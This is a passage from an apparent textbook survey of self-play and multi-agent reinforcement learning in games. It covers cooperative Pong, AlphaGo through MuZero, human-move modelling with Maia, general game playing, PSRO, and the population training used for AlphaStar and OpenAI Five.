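Competitive players served quickly and hit the ball at angles. When ρ was zero or below, serving could only lead to a loss, so the agents stopped choosing to serve. The game restarted only when one of their occasional random actions launched the ball, after about 400 frames.

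As the players' interests became more aligned, rallies at first got shorter. They were still only about six hits long at ρ = −0.5, when both players already lost from every missed ball, but jumped to hundreds of hits between −0.5 and −0.75. The averages for the last two rows vary enormously between games because some pairs found a way to keep the ball going indefinitely, by moving both paddles to the top edge of the screen and hitting the ball straight back and forth. At the edge, a random action could knock a paddle off course in only one direction.

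Tampuu and colleagues suspected that cooperation would have appeared at higher values of ρ if the networks had estimated rewards more accurately. In competitive games, both players usually predicted a future reward of about 0.5, although two equally good players should average zero. Meeting at the top edge works if both players do it, but each agent played only with the partner it had trained with, so the experiment did not test what happens with a partner that has learned something else.

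### Multiplayer Atari

The original Atari software supported only one player, so Tampuu and colleagues had to modify it. *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (Black, Terry and Santos, 2020) added multiplayer support for 18 titles, or 24 games counting alternative modes. Most are contests between two players, such as Boxing and Tennis. Others, such as Joust, mix competition with cooperation. In Joust, two players fight waves of computer-controlled enemies but can also score by attacking each other.

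Black and colleagues trained agents on every game by self-play, with the same network controlling all the players, and then measured their rewards against a random opponent. The Boxing agent learned to back away from punches and to push its opponent against the wall. The Tennis agent walked to the best spot for receiving a simple serve and stayed there. In Joust and Wizard of Wor, another mixed game, the trained agents did significantly worse than a random player would have. Black and colleagues suggest that the agents became too cautious because they had learned to expect attacks from each other.

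*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports a harder test than beating a random player, using five two-player Atari games. After each agent finishes training, a new adversary trains against it. In Boxing, which ends when one side reaches 100 points, the adversary beat five of the six agents by margins of 24.5 to 99.5 points. In Pong, it beat four of the six by 4 to 5 points.

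Against the remaining Boxing agent, the adversary lost by 90 points. Boxing treats both players alike, so an ideal adversary could at least break even by copying the agent's strategy. The 90-point loss therefore means the adversary had not learned to play well.

### Where single-player Atari stands

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark, and MuZero also achieved very high scores by searching with a learned model of each game. Agent57 learned from many copies of a game running in parallel. With less experience, some games remain difficult. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested agents on ten of the hardest games for 200 million frames each, about 39 days of continuous play. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns from a single copy of the game and discovers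 reusable skills, such as climbing down ladders. Its median score was 0.69 on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. Neither Wayfarer nor the agents it was compared with achieved a positive score in Pitfall!, a jungle game with long stretches between rewards.

Boxing against the built-in opponent is much easier. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DQN averaged 37 points after 10 million frames, while the newer methods DreamerV3 and MR.Q averaged 97 and 96.

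Language models can now write programs that play some of these games without training a neural network. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent running GPT-5.4 write rules for Breakout, watch the failures and revise the code. The resulting program reached the maximum score of 864. Results on other games were uneven. In Montezuma's Revenge, one program scored 400 points by following a fixed sequence of 86 movements, almost without reacting to the screen.

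Choosing the moves directly is harder for these models. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models that can read images, pausing the game while each model decided what to do. On the 16 games with a specialised reinforcement learning agent for comparison, that agent ranked first in 14. The models often misjudged motion, with accuracy between 47% and 74% on questions about which way an object was moving.

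### What a high score measures

A high score in Pong shows that an agent can turn pixels into well-timed actions. Researchers have to test it against different opponents to find out whether it has learned anything general about playing an opponent.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a DQN agent that dominated the built-in opponent but could not return the ball once the opponent's paddle was invisible. A person would hardly need to see that paddle to return the ball. But the opponent is scripted to follow the ball, so its paddle's height indicates the ball's height. The agent had come to rely on this to locate the ball, which is different from working out what the opponent would do.

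This shortcut depends on how the opponent is scripted. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared a Pong opponent that always follows the ball with one that follows it only when it is approaching. Agents frequently won with the full 21 points against the first opponent after about 6,000 rounds of training, but the agent facing the second had not scored more than 15 after 10,000, probably because the second opponent's paddle is a less reliable guide to the ball.

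Most other Atari games offer even less evidence about strategic reasoning because they have no opponent that adapts to the player. Montezuma's Revenge is hard because the player must make a long series of correct moves before any reward arrives, and Pitfall! is hard for similar reasons. Even in Pong and Boxing, the standard score measures only how well an agent does against one program it has met millions of times. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) found that changing the Pong opponent's behaviour during training made agents rely less on the kill shot and gave them skills that carried over better to other opponents.

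## Self-play with tree search, from AlphaGo to general game players

An Atari agent trains against whatever opponent the game provides, but a program learning a board game can train against copies or past versions of itself, which is called self-play. Between 2015 and 2018, the AI laboratory DeepMind combined self-play with tree search to produce programs that played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human, without modelling any particular opponent.

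### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. No program can search every continuation of either game. Chess programs instead looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a handcrafted formula, but nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go.

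Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, replaced the formula with neural networks in a program called AlphaGo. They first trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, to predict strong players' moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On new positions it picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

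Reinforcement learning then improved a copy of this network. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting too closely to its latest version. Training made the moves from won games more likely. The copy won over 80% of its games against the original network. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

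AlphaGo also needed a value network to estimate who would win from a given position. Training it on complete human games failed because all the positions in a game share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

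During a game, AlphaGo combined these parts using Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network suggested which moves to explore. AlphaGo scored each new position in the tree with the value network and with a rollout, in which a simpler, much faster policy played both sides to the end of the game. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. For suggesting moves, the original network trained on human games worked better than the stronger one trained by reinforcement learning, probably because people consider a range of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best.

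AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to defeat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, though DeepMind had not trained it specifically to play him.

### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

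AlphaGo's successor learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. A single network looks at the board and gives both the move probabilities, p, and a value, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. There are no rollouts. Training repeats four steps:

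1. **Search.** From the current position, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network.
2. **Play.** It picks a move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it. After the first 30 moves of a game, it always picks the most-tried move. It chooses both sides' moves in this way until the game ends.
3. **Store.** For every position, it saves π, the share of the simulations that each move received, and z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
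4. **Update.** Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The updated network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network in generating self-play games.

Each simulation in the search starts at the current position and works down the tree. At every position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

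Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of the earlier simulations that took this move, P(s, a) is the network's probability for it, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. N(s) is the sum of these counts over all moves at s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high network probability but that the search has rarely tried.

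Suppose 16 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves, and c = 1. Since √16 = 4, move A's bonus is 0.5 × 4 / 11 ≈ 0.18.

| Move | P | Times tried | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The next simulation follows C, which has the lowest average but has been tried only once. If it reaches a new position that the network values at −0.40 for the player choosing the move, C's average falls to (0.20 − 0.40) / 2 = −0.10 and its total to 0.17, so the simulation after that follows B.

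If the search stopped there, the counts would be 10, 6 and 2, which gives π = (0.56, 0.33, 0.11). The network's own probabilities were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the search has found C to be worse than the network estimated. Training passes this correction on to the network by reducing the loss

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. If the network's value for the position was 0.3 and the player won, this term would be (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The second term is smallest when p equals π. Here it is 0.97, and its minimum is 0.94. The third term, scaled by a small constant k, penalises large network weights, θ, to prevent overfitting.

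The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone. The network improves by copying the search's results, and the better network makes the next search stronger. In the final version, the network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

Independent learners can destabilise each other's training, as the earlier Q-learning examples showed. But AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had suggested. Silver and colleagues credit the search inside the training loop for this stability.

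After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It used 4 of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for the older program. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later preferred new ones. But it was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn early.

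### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero without the parts specific to Go. AlphaZero estimated the expected result of a game rather than the probability of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. It did not use the symmetry of the Go board under rotation and reflection. It also updated one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a new one won more than 55% of games against it.

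AlphaZero used almost identical settings for all three games. Using 5,000 chips to generate its training games, it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. Silver and colleagues then held matches of 100 games.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
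| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

Some people disputed the conditions of the chess match. DeepMind published a larger evaluation in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six, according to Scientific American. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against Elmo.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Its neural network made up for the difference by focusing the search on the most promising moves.

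### The opponent inside the search

These programs have no separate opponent model, but their tree search must still choose moves for the opponent. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the same network and selection rule for both sides and reverse the sign of the values, so a position worth 0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the other. The search therefore assumes that the opponent plays as the program would.

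In an informal game against Fan Hui, AlphaGo's search failed to predict his reply to one of its moves. Silver and colleagues report that, in his commentary after the game, Fan Hui preferred the predicted reply to the one he had played.

Planning against the opponent's best reply is usually enough to win at chess and Go. Both are two-player zero-sum games, so a move does at least as well against any other reply as it does against the best one. With enough simulations, the estimates from tree search converge to the values under perfect play, and a program that reached those values would play an equilibrium strategy.

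Real programs stop long before that point, so they can misjudge positions. Researchers have since trained adversaries that beat very strong Go programs by exploiting such errors. The approximation has been good enough against ordinary opponents, because weaker players make mistakes on their own.

The assumption costs something against a weaker player. Suppose a chess program can choose between a solid move that wins 70% of the time against anyone and a trap. The trap wins 95% of the time if the opponent misses the one correct reply, and only 10% if the opponent finds it. Since the search looks for the opponent's best reply, it values the trap at about 10% and plays the solid move. But against someone who misses the reply 80% of the time, the trap would win

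0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

of the games. The trap is the better choice whenever the opponent misses the reply more than about 71% of the time.

A program far stronger than its opponent gains little by considering the opponent's weaknesses, because it will probably win anyway. Those weaknesses matter more in positions that should be drawn or lost. If two moves both lead to a draw with correct play, a perfect search rates them equally, even if a human would find one much harder to answer. In a lost position, it rates every move as equally bad, so its ratings don't favour the move most likely to cause a mistake.

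AlphaZero does not exploit an opponent's peculiar habits, for a similar reason. Its network does not change during a match, so if an opponent falls into the same opening trap every time, AlphaZero does not learn to set it.

### Maia and the moves people actually play

A program needs a model of human play to estimate how often a person would miss the correct reply. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) built one called Maia in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Maia uses a version of AlphaZero's network design, but it learned to predict the next human move from human games on the website Lichess. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million games between players in a different narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on Lichess is about 1500.

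McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared Maia with Stockfish and with Leela, an open-source implementation of AlphaZero. They counted how often each program chose the same move as the human player, using about 500,000 positions for each group of players. The table shows the group whose moves each program predicted best.

| Program | Best-predicted rating group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 1 move ahead | 1900 | 39.1% |
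| Stockfish, looking 15 moves ahead | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weak version | 1100 | 31.4% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

(A "move" in the Stockfish rows is a move by one side.)

Websites often weaken a chess program by limiting how far ahead it searches, so that people have a chance of beating it. These results suggest that the weakened program is a poor model of a weak human, because it makes different mistakes from a beginner. Even when Stockfish looked only one move ahead, it matched the strongest group of players best.

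Maia predicts human moves without searching. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small tree search, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search corrected some of the mistakes that people make. Earlier work on AlphaGo Zero had also found that the better predictor of human moves was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human Go games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play program was beating it within a day of training.

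Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes, which matter most for setting traps. In principle, a program could estimate the trap's value against, say, a 1100-rated player by using Maia's probabilities for the opponent's moves in the search tree and its own judgement for everything else. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested only the predictions, so their results do not show how many more games such a program would win. Like any best response, its play could also do badly if the opponent model were wrong. If the supposed beginner always found the correct reply, the trap would win 10% of the time and the solid move 70%.

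Maia models the typical player at a given rating, not any one person. It predicts only about half of all moves, partly because many positions have several reasonable moves. *Maia-2* (2024) succeeded it with a single model. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still uses the original Maia as its baseline and reports a 25% improvement in prediction.

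### One algorithm, retrained for each game

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. The algorithm is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play shogi. For a new game, someone has to supply the rules, decide how to represent the board and moves as numbers, and train a network from scratch.

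MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, removed the need to supply the rules to the search. AlphaZero uses the rules to work out which position follows each move in its tree. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), MuZero learns to make these predictions with three functions:

- The representation function turns what the program has observed into a hidden state, a set of numbers.
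- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

During training, MuZero runs its model five steps ahead and compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with what actually happened and what later searches recommended. MuZero never has to reconstruct the board from its hidden state, so the hidden state can leave out anything that does not help with these predictions.

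MuZero still needs a working copy of the game for training. The game software supplies the legal moves in the current position and the result of each game. The search can consider illegal moves inside the tree, but the network learns to give them a very low probability because they never occur in its games.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median human-normalized score was 2,041%, and it outscored R2D2, the best earlier method, on 42 of them. Search mattered much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero's Go play kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, although its training searches took only a tenth of a second. In Atari, its scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations per move, and it played well even with one. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

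MuZero treats opponents differently in board games such as chess and Atari games such as Pong. In chess, the search tree branches on both players' moves, so the search again assumes an opponent like itself. In Pong, the tree branches only on the agent's own actions. The computer-controlled paddle is part of the environment, and the dynamics function has to learn how it affects the score. MuZero therefore learns an implicit model of that particular opponent, which could fail if the opponent's script changed.

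MuZero does not address games with hidden information, such as poker. Student of Games, a later system that plays both chess and poker, combines search with methods for finding equilibria.

### Players that receive the rules at the last minute

In general game playing, one program has to play games it has never seen, given only their rules. Early work, from 1968 on, focused on families of chess-like games (*Experimental Studies in General Game Playing*, 2020). In 2005, researchers at Stanford University introduced a common language for writing game rules and started an annual competition, which ran until 2016 according to *Regular Games* (2025).

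A description in this language lists the players, the starting position, the legal moves, what each move changes, when the game ends and who has won. The language has no built-in boards, decks of cards or even addition, so each description must define whatever it uses. *Procedural Content Generation for GDL Descriptions of Simplified Boardgames* (2015) explains that the language covers finite, deterministic games with any number of players and no hidden information. Players may move at the same time.

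*Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) describes competitions in which programs usually received the rules 30 to 120 seconds before a game and had 5 to 30 seconds for each move. That is far too little time to train a program the way AlphaZero was trained. Tree search suits the task better because it can start as soon as the program can simulate the game. But without a trained network, the program has to judge positions by quickly playing the game out from them or by using a heuristic derived from the rules.

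Language models can be used to write those rules of thumb. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly edit the code of a game-playing program. Their system tested each new version in play and built on the ones that did well. It kept the search code, which is the same for every game, separate from the heuristics, which are specific to each game. The heuristics suggest moves, score positions and, in games with hidden information, estimate what the program cannot see.

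Li and colleagues developed the search code on 50 games and then tested it on new ones. For each of 19 new human-designed games, the search code stayed the same, but a language model wrote several sets of heuristics from the rules, and a tournament selected the best set. Their system therefore needs less preparation for a new game than AlphaZero, but more than the competition programs.

| Program | What it needs before it can play a new game |
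|---|---|
| AlphaGo | The rules, many expert human games and new training |
| AlphaZero | The rules and new training by self-play |
| MuZero | A working copy of the game and new training |
| Competition programs | The rules, a minute or two in advance |
| Li and colleagues' programs | The rules as runnable code, and heuristics that a language model writes from them |

One of the discovered searches modifies AlphaGo Zero's selection rule. It multiplies the exploration constant c by 1 + 0.05 ln(number of legal moves), or about 1.18 for a typical chess position and 1.28 for Go. In games with hidden information, it increases exploration by a further 25%. Removing such changes one at a time had mixed effects, so no single change explains the improvement.

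Li and colleagues compared their search code with 15 established versions of tree search, giving every program the same heuristics and 50 milliseconds per decision. For each game, they ranked the programs with a method that allows for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The next table shows how often the discovered searches ranked above a standard search with AlphaZero's selection rule.

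| Test | Number of games | Share of games ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Games used in development | 50 | 65.2% |
| New human-designed games | 19 | 62.2% |
| New computer-generated games | 360 | 70.4% |
| Games with trained neural networks as heuristics | 17 | 52.9% |

The advantage carried over to games the system had never seen, including hundreds that did not exist before the study. It disappeared when trained neural networks supplied the move suggestions and position scores; the result, 52.9%, was not statistically different from 50%.

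Li and colleagues also tested opponent modelling in the hidden-information games, using code the language model had written to guess an opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions. Adding this code raised the discovered program's exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. The worst-case result got worse because a perfect adversary can choose actions that mislead the guesses. Li and colleagues did not measure in this test whether the code helped against ordinary opponents.

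Specialised programs remain much stronger in their own games. Across ten classic board and card games, dedicated engines at medium or full strength almost always beat the discovered programs. At the engines' easiest settings, the discovered programs scored 32% to 41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small 9 × 9 board and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues concluded that a better search makes good use of the knowledge in the heuristics but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

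## Gaps left by self-play and training against many opponents

AlphaGo Zero became stronger by repeatedly learning from games against its own best version. This works as long as each new version can also beat the earlier ones. In some games, a strategy that beats the latest version can lose to earlier ones, and training can go in circles. The usual remedy is population training, in which an agent plays against a set of different strategies, not only its latest copy. Self-play can also leave an agent vulnerable to strategies it never encountered. In Go, researchers who searched for such strategies found one that beats a superhuman program almost every time.

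### Why the latest copy is not enough

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program starts by always playing rock, and each new version is a best response to the one before. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats its predecessor but always loses to the version before that. Exploitability stays at 1, so the program makes no progress.

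A strategic cycle is a set of strategies that beat each other in a circle, and researchers call a game with such cycles non-transitive. Larger games also have these cycles. In a war game, an early attack may beat a player who invests in the economy, strong defences may beat the early attack, and the investor may outgrow a player who spent everything on defences.

Training with one partner can also make an agent depend on that partner's habits. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners to play laser tag in a small maze. They repeated the training, changing only the random seed, then paired agents from different runs so that each faced an unfamiliar opponent. On the simplest map, the two players' combined score fell from 30.4 to 20.0, a loss of 34%. On a map where the agents could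 see less of their surroundings, it fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a loss of 72%.

### Fictitious play

George Brown's fictitious play, which responds to the frequencies of past moves, avoids this cycle. In training, each new strategy is a best response to an equal mixture of all the previous ones. The table shows this process for rock-paper-scissors. When two responses tie, the program switches to the one it has not just been playing.

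| Earlier strategies (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response to the mixture | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 0 | Scissors | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Rock | 0.17 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Scissors | 0.08 |

Because the value of the game is 0, the last column is also the exploitability of the mixture. It shrinks as the mixture approaches one third for each move. In any two-player zero-sum game, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. The individual strategies don't converge to one, since each still always plays the same move. The program therefore has to play the whole mixture rather than its latest strategy.

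In a large game, each strategy may be a neural network, and storing and mixing thousands of them is impractical. Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, instead uses two networks per player. One learns a best response by Q-learning. The other learns to imitate the moves the first has made throughout training, so it approximates the average strategy.

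### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives a poor early strategy as much weight as a strong recent one. The double oracle method instead computes the weights by finding an equilibrium of a small game that contains only the strategies found so far. It then adds a best response to that equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, both players might start with only rock. The best response is paper, so the method adds it. The equilibrium of the game with rock and paper is to always play paper, so the method adds scissors next. With all three moves included, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No response earns more than 0 against this mixture, so the method stops. It reached the exact equilibrium after adding two strategies, whereas fictitious play was still exploitable for 0.08 a round after twelve. But it had to add every strategy in the game, which would be impractical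 if a larger game required the same.

Lanctot and colleagues generalised the method to games in which an exact best response is too hard to compute. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

1. **Start.** Give each player one strategy, such as random play.
2. **Measure.** Play the strategies against each other many times and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. **Weigh.** Use the table to compute a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability for each strategy in that player's set.
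4. **Train.** For each player, train a new strategy by reinforcement learning. In every game, draw the opponents' strategies at random from their meta-strategies.
5. **Add.** Put the new strategies into the sets and return to step 2 to fill in the missing payoffs.

The opponents do not change during step 4, so ordinary single-agent learning methods apply. PSRO becomes one of several older methods, depending on the rule used in step 3. The table shows the weights when the opponent has three finished strategies and is still training a fourth.

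| Method | Oldest | Second | Newest finished | Still training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best response to the previous version | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Double oracle | Equilibrium weight | Equilibrium weight | Equilibrium weight | 0 |

Lanctot and colleagues also gave every strategy a minimum probability of being chosen as an opponent. Otherwise, a new strategy might train only against the few in the equilibrium and play badly against everything else.

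PSRO needs a lot of computation and memory because each round requires a new training run and the payoff table grows quickly. With ten strategies for each of six players, the table has a million entries. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a less demanding approximation that trains a fixed number of strategies in parallel and does not store the table. In laser tag, it reduced the loss from meeting an unfamiliar opponent from 34% to 5.5% on the simplest map and from 72% to 15% on the hardest.

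In Leduc poker, exploitability fell faster at first with both versions of PSRO than with neural fictitious self-play, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. PSRO won more from fixed, weaker opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that its strategies had learned to recognise flaws in other players because each one trained against a range of opponents. A recent variant, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), uses language models to generate new strategies.

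### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind applied population training on a much larger scale to StarCraft II, a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Players choose one of three races, which have different units and need different strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* estimates that players have about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

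The program AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents with three different roles then trained by reinforcement learning in a league. The league regularly saved frozen copies of them as extra opponents and held almost 900 players by the end.

| Role | Agents | Opponents | Returns to the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat | Never |
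| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their earlier versions when the current ones are too strong | Each time the league saves a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | 25% of the time when the league saves a copy |

A main exploiter only has to find a weakness in the current main agents. Its own strategy can be easy to beat, because it will never play anyone outside the league. Once it wins more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, the league saves a copy of it, and the main agents have to learn to counter it. League exploiters do the same for weaknesses that all the saved players share.

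Fictitious play would choose opponents from the league with equal probability, but an agent learns little from a player it always beats. AlphaStar instead chose opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

(1 − P(A beats B))ᵖ

where p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose that p = 2 and that an agent beats three opponents 100%, 80% and 30% of the time. The weights are 0, 0.04 and 0.49, so the agent plays the hardest opponent in 92% of its games and the easiest in none. This matters for exploits. An exploiter with a rare but effective strategy would have almost no influence in an equal mixture of hundreds of players.

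Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. They measured playing strength by Elo rating, and forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
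| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half latest copy, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | About 70% |

Pure self-play produced a strong agent that could no longer beat some of its earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented this but was slow. Combining the two methods gave the best result on both measures. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

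Human games mattered even more to AlphaStar than the league did. Without them, its rating fell to 149. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games if it starts building aircraft it can't yet use, so trial and error steers it away from aircraft before it can learn to use them. Imitating human players gave AlphaStar a range of workable strategies from the start, and a penalty for straying too far from human play helped preserve them.

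After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official online ladder, with limits on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The version trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of them. Vinyals and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's opponents did not know whom they were facing, so these games do not measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

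### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a simpler mixture of opponents for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which played 80% of its training games against its latest copy and 20% against older versions. It had no exploiters and no human games to imitate. The same network controlled all five heroes, and training randomised the heroes and their equipment to expose the agent to a wide range of situations.

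OpenAI Five trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. It played a somewhat simplified version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items, and it used hand-written rules for decisions such as which equipment to buy.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Berner and colleagues then opened it to the public for four days to see whether unusual tactics could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% without the 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, which were counted as wins. Twenty-nine teams won the 42 games it lost, so at least one team beat it more than once.

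OpenAI Five was still far from the best possible play. Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch with the final version of the software and about a fifth of the original computation. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the agent that had beaten the champions.

### The spinning-top account

Mostly playing the latest copy worked surprisingly well in Dota 2 and Go, if cycles are so common. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It describes the strategies in a game as forming an upright spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

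One end is narrow because perfect players cannot beat one another, so they cannot form cycles. The other is narrow because there are few ways to play so badly that one loses to everybody. In between, players can be good at some things and bad at others, so cycles can form among them.

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that long games contain enormous cycles. In Go, players exchange many moves before either side has won, so a strategy could use harmless early moves to recognise its opponent, then win against some opponents and deliberately lose to others. Choosing which opponents each strategy beats can create any cycle, and for Go the argument gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nearly perfect players cannot be part of a cycle built this way, because deliberately losing would make them far from perfect.

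To measure the width in practice, the researchers sort a sample of strategies into layers. They compute an equilibrium of the game restricted to the sample, and the strategies it uses form the top layer. They then remove those strategies and repeat with the rest. A layer of one strategy has no cycle, while rock, paper and scissors would form a layer of three.

The size of the layers determines how many opponents an agent needs. In a game where beginners can play only rock, paper or scissors and experts have a strategy that beats all three, an agent trained to beat rock may just learn paper. If it has to beat all three, it must learn the expert strategy. When the training population contains a whole layer, any strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer. An agent therefore needs the most opponents at middling skill, where the layers are largest, and can manage with few near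 the top. Starting from human games, as AlphaStar did, may help by placing an agent above the largest layers.

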